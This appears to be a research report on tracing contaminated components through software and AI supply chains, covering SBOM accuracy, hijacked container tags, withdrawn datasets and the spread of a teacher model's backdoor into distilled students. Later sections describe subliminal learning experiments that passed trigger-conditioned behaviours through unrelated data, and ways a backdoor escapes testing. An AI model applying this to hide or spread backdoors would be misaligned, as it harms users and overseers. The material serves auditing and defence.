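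The higher average helps little if the contaminated teacher belongs to a poorly documented family. Recall is also harder to judge from the search results, because nearly all of them would come from well-documented families and investigators might conclude that good documentation was normal.

The longest model families on Hugging Face are evidence of such clustering. Laufer and colleagues could see a chain only where publishers had declared its links. If each link had an independent 30 percent chance of being declared, a chain of 40 generations would almost never appear in full. Even at 90 percent, it would appear less than 2 percent of the time. The publishers of those models must have declared parents far more consistently than most publishers do.

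Records may also get worse from one generation to the next. Laufer and colleagues compared pairs of parent and child models and found that the parent's model card was about twice as long on average. If *p* fell from 0.9 to 0.6 to 0.3 over three generations, a search would find 16 percent of the items at depth three, compared with 22 percent for a constant 0.6. However, a shorter card does not necessarily have worse lineage information. About 30 percent of the derived models had cards whose wording indicated that software had generated them, and such software can fill in the base model when the publisher would have forgotten.

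### The children of 16,977 flagged models

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, an October 2026 study, comes closest to a real search for the descendants of bad models. It used base-model tags to trace fine-tuned copies of 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged, mostly for dangers such as hidden code that runs when someone loads the file.

The researchers found 419 fine-tuned children, which came from only 136 of the flagged models, or 0.8 percent. Four of those models accounted for about half of the children. Ultralytics' YOLO11, which detects objects in images, had 100; BARTBana_v5 had 50; the medical language model medalpaca-7b had 32; and a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT had 24. The 419 children had 22,963 downloads in total.

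The scanner had also flagged 43 of the children, but that number is not a reliable estimate of how many inherited the problem. Most of the sentiment classifier's children, for example, had never been scanned.

The number of children is small partly because many people run a model as it is and never publish a modified version. The researchers searched GitHub for the names of the flagged models and found references to 3,757 of them in 5,040 code repositories. They also found 1,239 applications on Hugging Face that used at least one flagged model. The sentiment classifier had 24 children but appeared in 449 repositories and 82 applications. An organization responding to a contaminated teacher would need to search for these direct uses as well as for descendants, because a model with no recorded descendants can still be widely used.

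References in code were easier to find in one way, because a program has to name a model to download it. Nothing similar forces the publisher of a fine-tuned model to name its base model.

### Why declared base models give a lower bound

The researchers regard their counts as a likely lower bound. The count of 419 children is probably low mainly because declaring a base model is optional. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30 percent of Hugging Face models specify a parent. They noted that companies and laboratories hold many more models in private repositories, where a public search cannot find them.

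The size of the shortfall depends on the share of derived models that name their parents, which is unknown. If that share is 49 percent and the children of flagged models are typical, flagged models have about 850 children in total, including the 419 declared ones. If it is 30 percent, they have about 1,400. Neither figure includes the children's own descendants.

Researchers can recover some undeclared links from other public information. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) started with the base-model tags and, where a model had none, checked other metadata. One useful source was the configuration file of an adapter, a small set of additional weights that works only with a particular base model.

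The text of a model card can also identify the base model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 derived models after removing the tags from their cards. A simple program that picked out every model name in the text found the correct base model in 54.3 percent of cases, nearly always as the first name mentioned. The rate is probably lower for models published without a tag, since a publisher who leaves out the tag may not have written a card either.

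Suppose, optimistically, that the text names the base model 54 percent of the time whether or not there is a tag. If 49 percent of derived models have a tag, a search using both tags and text would find the parent of 77 percent of them. The chance of tracing T to F would still be only about 5 percent with the lower dataset rate, or 30 percent with the higher one.

Calling the count a lower bound also assumes that the declared links are true. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that Hugging Face does not verify the base-model field. A publisher could name the wrong parent by mistake, or claim descent from a famous model to attract attention. False links add models that do not belong on the list, so only the number of correct links is strictly a lower bound. There is no good estimate of how many links are false.

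The largest omission from a count of the models that declare a contaminated teacher as their base would be its distilled students, because the base-model field does not cover distillation. Even if every publisher filled in the field correctly, the count could include every fine-tuned copy of the teacher and still omit all of its students, along with everything other people had made from them.

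## Out-of-date records and withdrawn versions still in use

Some records are wrong from the start, like the Java manifests that list a safe version of a library when the archive contains a vulnerable one. Others become wrong when the software or dataset changes.

Suppose the owner of the payroll program compiles an SBOM in January that correctly lists report-writer 3.2.0 and every library it brings in. In March a developer rebuilds the program for an unrelated reason. The manifest allows report-writer "3.0 or later" and there is no lock file, so the package manager installs version 3.3.0, which needs different libraries. The SBOM now describes a program the company no longer runs. *On the Way to SBOMs* (2023) points out that whenever the software changes, someone has to generate a new SBOM, with a new timestamp, rather than update the old one.

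A record can also become wrong even when the software it describes stays the same. This happens if the record identifies a component by a label that the publisher later attaches to something else.

### Labels that move

Every container image has a digest, but people usually refer to images by tags such as "latest" or "v2.1.20". Whoever controls the publisher's account can move a tag to a different image at any time. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026) describes an attack that relied on this. On 22 April 2026, an attacker used stolen credentials to log in to Docker Hub as the security company Checkmarx. The attacker replaced the images behind five existing tags of KICS, a tool that scans configuration files, and added two tags for a version Checkmarx had not released. The altered tool still worked but also sent its results, which often include passwords, to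 the attacker.

Within about half an hour, a new image in the repository triggered a review at Docker, which later restored the legitimate image from 3 March. The tag v2.1.20 had therefore pointed to a good image, then a malicious one, then the good one again. Three teams that downloaded it at different times could have these records:

| Downloaded | Record with the name only | Record with the digest |
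|---|---|---|
| 21 April | kics v2.1.20 | digest of the good image |
| 22 April, during the attack | kics v2.1.20 | 2588a448... |
| 24 April | kics v2.1.20 | digest of the good image |

The second team cannot tell from the name alone that it received the malicious image. If it checks what v2.1.20 refers to now, it will find the good image and might wrongly conclude that its own copy was safe. If it has the digest, it can find its copy on Docker's published list of malicious digests. It has to compare the right kind of digest, because Docker gives one for the whole image and a separate one for the version built for each type of processor.

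Restoring the tag also did not remove malicious copies that users had already saved. Docker told users to delete those copies from their caches and mirrors, and to download KICS by digest in the future. It could also notify the few users whose downloads of the malicious images appeared in its data.

Software developers similarly use tags to mark releases in Git, the system most of them use to track changes to code. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2026) compared successive archived copies of public repositories from 2016 to 2025. It found 626,008 cases in which a tag had moved and about 9.5 million in which one had disappeared. In 68 percent of the moves, the code itself had changed. These alterations occurred in only 0.4 percent of the repositories with tags, but the true number is higher because the archive misses changes made between two copies.

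Many of these tag moves were probably harmless. Some of GitHub's own guidance encourages developers to keep moving a major version's tag to the latest release. But a tag that has stayed the same for months can still be moved to malicious code. In March 2025, attackers compromised tj-actions/changed-files, a widely used automation tool. In one copy of its repository, Rapaport and colleagues saw 346 tags move to the same malicious code on one day. Before that, 340 of them had not changed for at least 148 days.

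Nix, a package manager, records the expected digest of each package's source code along with the tag. Rapaport and colleagues found 32 Nix packages that used a tag that had previously been altered. Seven of these failed to build when the researchers switched off Nix's store of saved files. In four cases the tag had disappeared, and in three the code no longer matched the digest. Nix stopped instead of silently building different software, but it could not recover the original code with only a digest and no saved copy.

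### How often SBOMs are out of date

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often SBOMs lag behind the software organizations are running, or by how long. The closest study is *Software Bills of Materials in Maven Central*, by Gamage, Gonzalez Fernandez and colleagues (2025). They sampled about 1.4 million releases, a tenth of those in Maven Central, and found that only 7,290 came with an SBOM. They then compared 13,687 CycloneDX SBOMs with a separate map of the repository's dependencies.

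In 82 percent of cases, the SBOM listed the same number of direct dependencies as the map. Of these SBOMs, 47 still disagreed with the map, mostly about versions. For instance, the SBOM for one release of Apache ORC's examples listed version 2.2.0 of a library when the release depended on 3.3.4. The entry may have been left over from an earlier release, but the researchers did not establish the cause. Many of the other mismatches may not be errors, because SBOMs often count a project's own parts as dependencies and the map does not.

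This study cannot show how SBOMs age. A published release never changes, so an accurate SBOM for it stays accurate. An SBOM goes out of date when an organization installs a newer release and keeps the old SBOM. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the software on a sample of running systems with the SBOMs their owners had on file.

Public code could provide a partial substitute. Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli (2025), in *Wild SBOMs*, collected more than 78,000 different SBOM files from public repositories and recorded how many times each had changed. Researchers could compare those changes with changes to the projects' dependencies, but this would not cover software that companies run privately.

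For now, the evidence is mostly practitioners' impressions. Participants in an industry meeting said vendors do not always update SBOMs with every change (*S3C2 Summit 2024-09*, 2025). The literature review by O'Donoghue and colleagues cites practitioners who see keeping SBOMs current as a lot of work for little reward. According to *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025), researchers offered 40 open-source projects SBOMs with information about known flaws. Most projects did not accept them as they were, because the developers wanted SBOMs that would be updated continuously. Government participants in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) also wanted continuous updates but thought the idea seemed unrealistic.

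If a company rebuilds a program every week but generates an SBOM every 13 weeks, the SBOM describes the current build for only one week in 13, or about 8 percent of the time. Most searches would still give the right answer, because most rebuilds do not add or remove the component in question. The risk of a wrong answer is greatest just after an emergency, when many teams replace the same library within days and an SBOM from the week before is wrong about that library.

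### Log4j downloads four years later

Safe versions of Log4j have been available since December 2021, but developers still download the vulnerable ones. According to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*, they downloaded Log4j from Maven Central nearly 300 million times in 2025, and about 13 percent of those downloads, or 40 million, were of versions with the Log4Shell flaw.

Sonatype operates Maven Central, so it has better data on these downloads than anyone else, but it is also a security vendor and has a commercial interest in showing that companies manage their components badly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* gives Sonatype's figures by country, which range from 8 percent in Brazil and France to 29 percent in India. These figures come from the same download data, so they are not independent confirmation.

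The number of downloads can be much higher or lower than the number of installations. Automated build servers may fetch the same file every time they build a program. A server that does this 20 times a day makes 7,300 downloads a year, so about 5,500 such servers could account for all 40 million. Some downloads may also come from researchers testing the flaw. But a company can download Log4j once, save it on an internal server and install it on thousands of machines, and a program that has been running unchanged since 2021 adds nothing to the count for 2025. The figure therefore cannot be used to work out how many systems are vulnerable, or whether they make up 13 percent of the total.

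Developers are still using old versions of Log4j in new work. ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on* reports Sonatype's explanation that developers choose a version once, copy the build file from one program to the next and never revisit the choice. Other libraries can also bring in an old Log4j that nobody is responsible for. A company that removed every vulnerable copy in January 2022 could have reintroduced one in 2025 by reusing an old build file. To catch it, the company would need to keep its list of bad versions and repeat its search.

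### Datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Withdrawn datasets can stay in use in much the same way. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence, from two datasets that researchers used to train systems for recognizing people: Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, which contains pictures of faces, and DukeMTMC, which was made for tracking people across several cameras. The creators took both offline in 2019 after critics objected to how the images were collected and how others were using them.

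Peng and colleagues listed the datasets and models they could find that derived from each one, then collected papers that cited the originals or these derivatives. They read about a fifth of the papers to see which had used the data. In papers published in 2020, this sample contained 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives and 73 of DukeMTMC or its derivatives. If the sample is typical, there were about 270 and 365 uses in all. Some of those projects may have begun before the withdrawal, but the data was also still easy to get:

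| After withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | available on two other sites | no copy found |
| Derived datasets still available | 5 | 2 |
| Repositories with trained models | 20 | none found |

Removing the original DukeMTMC dataset had little effect because most people were using datasets derived from it. In an earlier count published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the DukeMTMC data in at least 116 of 135 papers that used it came from derived datasets.

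Some of the continued use was deliberate. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) openly used a cleaned copy of MS-Celeb-1M from a group at Imperial College London. Its authors knew that Microsoft had removed the original, but wanted to study a realistic face recognition system. Microsoft had said only that it took the dataset down "because the research challenge is over", without telling anyone to stop using it.

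It is unclear how long this went on. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects on GitHub still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in earlier work. But the researchers found them by searching Google for the dataset's name, which could easily miss projects using a derivative under another name. Peng and colleagues treat their own counts as lower bounds because they knew of no systematic way to find all of a dataset's derivatives.

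Corrections to a document also fail to reach datasets that contain copies of it. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. In a sample of these, 79 percent had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection. The estimate depends on matching titles and years, and an AI model did most of the checking. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool. The result is still plausible, because a retraction notice is a separate document that someone has to connect to the copy.

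Gracia also tested whether five language models could tell an original passage of EU law from its official correction. When the models saw both versions without labels, they chose the corrected one 53 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. When each version was dated and labeled as the original or the correction, they chose correctly 93 percent of the time. A withdrawn text can look as good as its replacement, so its status has to be kept with it.

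### LAION-5B and the models trained on it

The withdrawal of LAION-5B was more thorough. LAION, the nonprofit that publishes the dataset, took it offline on 19 December 2023 in response to the Stanford report of child sexual abuse material. The dataset consists of links to pictures on the web, not the pictures themselves (LAION, 2023). A link has the same weakness as a tag, because a website's owner can put a different picture at the same address.

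In early 2023, LAION computed a digest of every picture so that nobody could slip false ones into the dataset. It later used these digests in the clean-up, comparing them with lists of digests of known abuse material from child protection organizations and the Stanford researcher David Thiel. LAION identified 2,236 suspect links this way without opening any of them (LAION, 2024). In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B.

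LAION urged people who still had the old dataset to delete it or move to the new one. It also suggested cleaning derived datasets by comparing them with Re-LAION-5B and removing every entry from the original that is missing from the new version. Because LAION had removed tens of millions of other entries, the comparison does not reveal which of the removed entries were illegal. This method works well for people who know their dataset came from LAION-5B, but it does not identify those who are unaware of it.

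Cleaning the dataset also did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that the makers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen all disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B. Stanford had recommended withdrawing such models, but there seems to have been no coordinated effort to do so. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel was still calling for the withdrawal of "tainted models" when LAION published the cleaned dataset.

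Stanford had singled out an older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit images, but it remained on Hugging Face for more than eight months after the report. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) identifies it as version 1.5. The company Runway removed it the day before LAION's announcement, and days after a researcher had asked why it was still available. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained. The removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded or models they had made from it.

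Newer models are harder to check. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that the 2024 model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mentions only "a wide variety of data", including synthetic data and filtered public data. That description is too vague to show whether the model had any connection to LAION-5B.

The reissue also made some existing records misleading. LAION's Hugging Face page for the English part of the cleaned dataset lists 33 models as trained on it. Four of the first six were last updated in October 2023 or February 2024, but LAION dates the cleaned files to July 2024, so those four cannot have been trained on them. The old dataset's address probably now leads to the new page, so models tagged with the old name appear under the new one. Someone looking for models trained on the withdrawn dataset could conclude from this list that those models used the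 cleaned version.

### What a search needs from old records

The same thing could happen to dataset D, the collection of teacher T's answers. Suppose D's owner learns in June that T has a backdoor, and replaces the answers with human-written text. The owner could keep records of both versions:

```
dataset D, version 1
  digest:      SHA-256 7b1e...
  made from:   teacher T, answers from 1-31 March
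  published:   10 April
  withdrawn:   20 June, contaminated teacher

dataset D, version 2
  digest:      SHA-256 c85a...
  made from:   human-written text
  published:   20 June
```

If the owner keeps only the second record, an investigator who looks up D in July will find no connection to T, and so will miss student S and the models made from it, F and M. With both records, the investigator at least knows that every model trained on D might be exposed.

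The date of training can sometimes show which version the laboratory used. If the laboratory recorded that it trained S from 2 to 9 May, it must have used version 1, because version 2 did not exist yet. If it trained S in July, it may have used version 2 or a copy of version 1 that it downloaded in April. In that case, only the file's digest or a reliable record of when the laboratory downloaded it would show which version it used.

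Records also have to remain available after the item they describe is deleted. When Microsoft took down the website for MS-Celeb-1M, the dataset's license disappeared too, though copies of the data remained. A similar loss could hide models descended from a contaminated teacher. Suppose the laboratory acts responsibly on the alert by withdrawing S, but also deletes its model card. F's card still names S, but no remaining record connects S to D and T, so the search misses the exposed models F and M.

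To prevent this, the laboratory could delete the weights of S but keep an entry with its name, digest, sources, dates and the reason for withdrawal. The entry would take up little space and would not let anyone use the model. The laboratory would need to keep it available for as long as people might still have copies of S or models made from it. Judging by Log4j, that could be many years.

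## Which descendants carry the backdoor

Even a search with perfect records would only produce a list of exposed items. In software, many of them may be unaffected because they never run the vulnerable code.

### False alarms from accurate SBOMs

Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2026), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, measured how many software alerts concern code that a program actually uses. They first tried to make the SBOMs as accurate as possible so that errors would not distort the result. They took existing lock files from 2,414 open-source projects in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP, or generated new ones where they could, and ran two SBOM tools, Syft and Trivy, on these files.

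The two tools produced identical lists, which matched the lock files completely. Because the lock files were both the tools' input and the researchers' answer key, this result shows that the tools can read a lock file correctly, but not that a lock file names everything in a program, including any copied libraries.

Lock files still make a large difference. The manifest of gym, a Python library from OpenAI, lists 15 dependencies, and both tools found only the five that had an exact version number. After the researchers generated a lock file for gym, both tools found the same 32 dependencies.

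Zhou and colleagues then ran two scanners that compare SBOMs with databases of known flaws. They checked the alerts for 16 projects by hand, four in each language. They could confirm only nine of the 113 alerts, so 92 percent were false alarms. Twelve of the 16 projects had no confirmed flaw. In one Ruby project, ten alerts concerned one library, activesupport, whose vulnerable parts the project never loaded.

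The scanners correctly identified projects that contained the vulnerable versions, but their precision in finding affected projects was 8 percent. Sixteen projects are too few to establish the rate for software in general, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have overlooked some real flaws.

Tracing which functions a program calls removes many false alarms. It cut the 113 alerts to 42 and kept all nine confirmed flaws, although about four in five of the remaining alerts were still false. Software can do the tracing if the vulnerability database names the affected functions, as Go's does. In 12 Go projects, an automated check cut 121 alerts to 31. Most advisories for other languages describe the functions only in prose, if they mention them at all, so someone has to read each one.

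### Declaring a product unaffected

A vendor that has done this work can share the result in a VEX statement. VEX stands for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, a format that accompanies an SBOM and gives a product's status for a particular flaw. The makers of report-writer, the library in the payroll program, might publish this:

```
product:  report-writer 3.2.0
flaw:     Log4Shell
status:   not affected
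reason:   the vulnerable code is never run
```

The owner of the payroll program could then give report-writer a low priority, even though its SBOM lists a vulnerable Log4j. The statement applies only to version 3.2.0, because a later release might start using the vulnerable code.

Zhou and colleagues point out that VEX is only a way of communicating. It moves the work of checking from the customer to the vendor, but the format does not verify that the vendor checked properly. Customers had the same difficulty verifying vendors' assurances about Log4j in 2021.

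The developer of a student model could publish a similar statement but would have trouble justifying it. A program's developer can often show that nothing calls the defective function, but a model has no separate function to rule out. The student model's developer would have to rely on testing the model, which can miss a backdoor if the testers do not know the trigger.

### Bad examples in the teacher's answers

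A teacher can pass on a backdoor through visible examples of the bad behavior. Suppose 50 of the 100,000 prompts behind dataset D contain the phrase that makes teacher T write insecure code. D then includes 50 insecure answers, each next to the phrase that triggered it. Student S may learn the connection when it trains on D.

Someone who knows the phrase can find those 50 answers and delete them. An investigator who doesn't know it could look for insecure code, but would also find ordinary programming mistakes and might miss a subtle vulnerability. If none of the prompts had contained the phrase, T would have answered them all normally and there would be nothing to delete. An investigator would then naturally conclude that D was safe.

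### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that has nothing to do with that trait. They called this subliminal learning. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, and several later studies describe their main experiment:

1. The researchers gave a model a trait, such as a love of owls, through a standing instruction or by fine-tuning it. This model was the teacher.
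2. They asked the teacher to continue short sequences of random numbers.
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers and asked it about its favorite animal.

The student showed a preference for owls, although it had trained only on numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter removed 23 to 38 percent of the teacher's answers and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest.

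Cloud and colleagues saw the same effect when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and in a small image model. Both harmful behavior and harmless preferences could pass on this way. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) report in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that other language models that inspected the number sequences could not tell which animal the teacher liked.

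The effect appeared when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not, for example, when the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the student was one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Vo and colleagues describe this condition slightly more loosely, as a shared base model or two base models that behave alike.

Other researchers have since reproduced the basic effect many times. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), for instance, demonstrates it on seven new tasks.

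### Why a shared base model helps

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes Cloud and colleagues' mathematical argument for the condition. Under certain assumptions, a student that starts with the same weights as its teacher moves toward the teacher when it learns from the teacher's outputs, whatever those outputs are about.

A simplified version shows how this works. Let *d* be the list of differences between the teacher's weights and the student's, and suppose they are small. For a given prompt, the two models' outputs differ by about *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how strongly each weight influences each part of the output. One training step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs changes the student's weights by:

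change = η *J*ᵀ*Jd*

Here η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step, and *J*ᵀ is the table with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying the change by *d* shows whether it points toward the teacher:

*d* · change = η |*Jd*|²

A square cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the subject of the prompt. Since *d* includes whatever produced the teacher's preference for owls, a student that learns to continue numbers more like the teacher may also acquire that preference.

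The argument covers only a single small training step and does not guarantee that the trait becomes strong enough to notice. It also assumes that the trait is in the teacher's weights rather than in a standing instruction. It no longer applies when the teacher and student have different base models, because weights in the same position then have different functions.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes, more specifically, that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed shift in its internal activity that imitates the effect of the teacher's trait. This could help explain why some traits pass on more easily, since a single shift can imitate some traits better than others.

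### Transfer between different base models

Later experiments have weakened the shared-base condition but not removed it. Tang and colleagues used families of small models with known training histories so that they could change one factor at a time. They trained students on numbers generated by teachers with a preference for an animal, then compared them with control students whose teachers had no such preference. The table shows how often a student's preference was stronger than every control's, and the median increase in those cases.

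| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

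Some transfer therefore occurred even between models with different designs, but it was usually slight. The researchers tried many training settings to see whether transfer was possible at all, so the percentages are not estimates of how often it happens in practice. Most of the models were also tiny by current standards, with 160 million weights.

Ordinary text may carry a trait between unrelated models better than numbers do. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) discuss experiments in which a teacher model with a preference, for example for the United Kingdom, answered everyday instructions. The researchers removed answers that mentioned the subject, using fixed rules and an AI judge told what to look for. Student models from other families still acquired the preference. Later investigators found faint traces of it in the remaining text,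 and people and language models could often recognize these traces. If they explain the result, the students learned from visible evidence that the filter missed.

That possibility matters for dataset D because its programming answers contain far more meaning than a list of numbers. A laboratory that built S on a different base model from T's could reasonably expect the risk to be lower, but not zero.

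A teacher can also influence a student without writing any of its training text. Hu and colleagues used a small model to select 25,000 pairs of answers from an existing collection of 740,000, choosing pairs that fitted an instruction to flatter users. Five models trained on the selection all became more inclined to agree with users, including four unrelated to the small model. Tang and colleagues tested another arrangement, in which the student wrote the text and the teacher only supplied probabilities for each next word. The teacher's preference still passed to the student. In both cases, a record that named only the author of the text would omit the teacher.

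### A backdoor learned from numbers

Unlike a preference for owls, a backdoor requires a student model to learn both a behavior and its trigger. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student could learn both from unrelated data.

The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The resulting teachers answered in French on 95.5 percent of prompts with female names and never on the others. The researchers then had the teachers continue number sequences, and trained students from the same base model on about 90,000 of these continuations. The students' training data contained no names and no French.

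On average, the three students answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with female names, with a range of 15.0 to 38.8 percent, and on 0.0 percent of prompts with male names or no name. They also answered in French on an average of 20.2 percent of prompts with female names that the teachers had never trained on, so they had learned something more general than a list of names.

The students acquired only a partial copy of the backdoor, with about a quarter of the teacher's response rate. The researchers had made conditions favorable to transfer by keeping only the half of the number sequences most characteristic of the teacher and training the students on the teacher's probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word). These probabilities contain much more information than the numbers the teacher chose.

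A second experiment is more relevant to dataset D because D contains only T's finished answers. In that experiment, the students saw only the chosen numbers, and the researchers needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000. A student first answered in French after about 3.4 million training examples. Its rate of French answers reached 17.0 percent, then fell to 8.5 percent by the last saved checkpoint. It still never answered in French for male names.

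The amount of data needed to pass on a trait without visible examples depends on the trait and the type of text, so these numbers don't show that D, with 100,000 answers, is too small to pass on a backdoor this way. In the same study, a teacher that was good at counting letters answered 11,000 ordinary instructions, and the researchers removed anything about letters or spelling. Training on the finished answers raised a student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. The student already had some of this skill, which may have made the skill easier to acquire than an arbitrary trigger.

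The letter-counting experiment also supports the shared-base condition. A student built on Nemotron, a different base model, scored 9.5 percent after training on the teacher's answers, and its control scored 9.3 percent.

Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as proof that such transfer is possible, but do not estimate how often it happens in commercial distillation. Nobody has published a comparable test with a security hole as the hidden behavior, so the risk to S is inferred from a harmless example.

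### The same data can affect one student and not another

Whether a student inherits a trait depends on the training method as well as the data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depended on LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only an adapter instead of changing all of a model's weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

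Feng and colleagues found that whether a student picks up its teacher's preference depends partly on how much data the student has. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student trained with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favorite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student whose weights were all trained. With 500,000 sequences, full training also transferred the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues observed transfer with full training too, so a developer cannot rule out the effect by avoiding adapters.

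Nief and colleagues' finding about system prompts, the standing instructions that many models receive at the start of every conversation, has held up better. One student named the wolf in about 50 percent of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 13 percent when there was none. Vo and colleagues saw the same pattern with owls. A student could therefore seem unaffected to a tester who omits the system prompt and still show the trait to users whose conversations include it.

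Some student models show no effect under the usual training method but do under a different one. When Hu and colleagues trained two Llama models on number sequences, the models' preferences barely changed, but the researchers could still recover the teacher's trait from the data. When they changed the training method, for example by adding meaningless words to the system prompt, the Llama models acquired the trait.

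A clean student therefore does not prove that its dataset is clean. Even if S is unaffected, another laboratory could train on D in a different way and get a model that carries the trait. A "not affected" statement could apply to S but should not extend to D or to other models trained on D.

Precautions are also hard to judge without testing the trained model. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tried rewording the prompts in the training data, but students often acquired the trait anyway. A training method that kept the student's outputs close to the base model's, especially at the start, worked better. In students trained on math problems, it reduced the average increase in the trait from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points, with little loss of mathematical skill. Yet Feng and colleagues found that several other ways of limiting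 how much a student changes made transfer stronger. The two studies used different methods and data, so neither supports a general rule that limiting change is safe or harmful.

The inherited trait may also differ from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined preferences for 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colors, and found that students often gained related preferences too. A related preference often grew more in the student than the teacher's own preference did. If backdoors behave similarly, S might write a different kind of insecure code from T, and a search for T's exact fault would miss it.

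A trait can even appear in a different kind of output. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) took a student model that had learned an animal preference from numbers and used it to interpret text for an image generator. The generator then drew that animal more often than it did with the original model. Preferences for colors and styles did not carry over to the images.

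### Why a cleaned dataset still descends from its teacher

Every unaltered copy of log4j-core 2.14.1 contains the same flaw, so an investigator who has found a copy only needs to know whether the program uses the vulnerable code. A student model S, however, may have inherited all of the backdoor in its teacher T, a weakened or altered version, or nothing, so descent from T is a reason to examine S but does not prove that S is dangerous.

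The software study's figure for how few exposed projects may be affected does not apply to models. Nobody has measured what share of a contaminated teacher's descendants inherit its backdoor. Withdrawing every descendant might remove many harmless models, but keeping them all might leave dangerous ones in use.

Investigators can at least decide which models to examine first. If T and S were both made from the public base model B, S would be a high priority even if D contained no visible bad examples. If S came from an unrelated base, investigators could start by checking D for examples of the bad behavior and treat subliminal transfer as a smaller risk. The fine-tuned copy F would be a priority whenever S was affected, because F began with S's weights. To make these decisions, investigators need to know the link between the teacher and the student, and the base model of each.

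Cleaning also works differently in the two fields. Replacing a vulnerable Log4j with a fixed version removes the flaw from the program. Deleting the 50 insecure answers from D removes the visible examples, but the other 99,950 answers still came from T. The record of the cleaned dataset should therefore keep the connection:

```
dataset D, cleaned version
  digest:      SHA-256 e04f...
  made from:   dataset D, version 1
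  removed:     50 answers with insecure code
  ancestor:    teacher T, answers from 1-31 March
```

If the owner deleted the last line and the link to version 1 because the dataset now looked clean, nobody could trace a later student back to T, even with the cleaned version's new digest.

### Several generations, mixed data and further training

The best evidence on longer chains comes from Vo and colleagues, who tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same Qwen model, trained only on number sequences generated by the previous one. The original teachers mentioned owls in every test answer. The share of answers mentioning owls fell to 55.6 percent after one step and 21.1 percent by the tenth generation.

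Most of the loss came at the first step. Over the last nine steps, the students kept an average of about 90 percent of the previous generation's rate. If every step had reduced the rate by the same proportion as the first, the final rate would have been 0.556¹⁰, or about 0.3 percent.

In this experiment, the trait lasted longer than many lineage records would. If each record had a 60 percent chance of naming its source, investigators could trace only 0.6 percent of the models ten steps away back to the original teacher. The trait could still be active in models that no one could connect to that teacher.

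However, the researchers chose two of the three teachers because a large share of their answers passed the filter, so the chains were not a random sample. In a fourth chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so few of its answers passed and the trait did not survive. Every generation shared a base model, and nobody has repeated the experiment with a backdoor.

Real datasets usually combine several sources, so the teacher may have supplied only a small part. Hu and colleagues replaced varying shares of a 10,000-item dataset with numbers from sources that had no animal preference. The students' preference generally grew with the share from the biased teacher, which suggests that dilution weakens the transfer.

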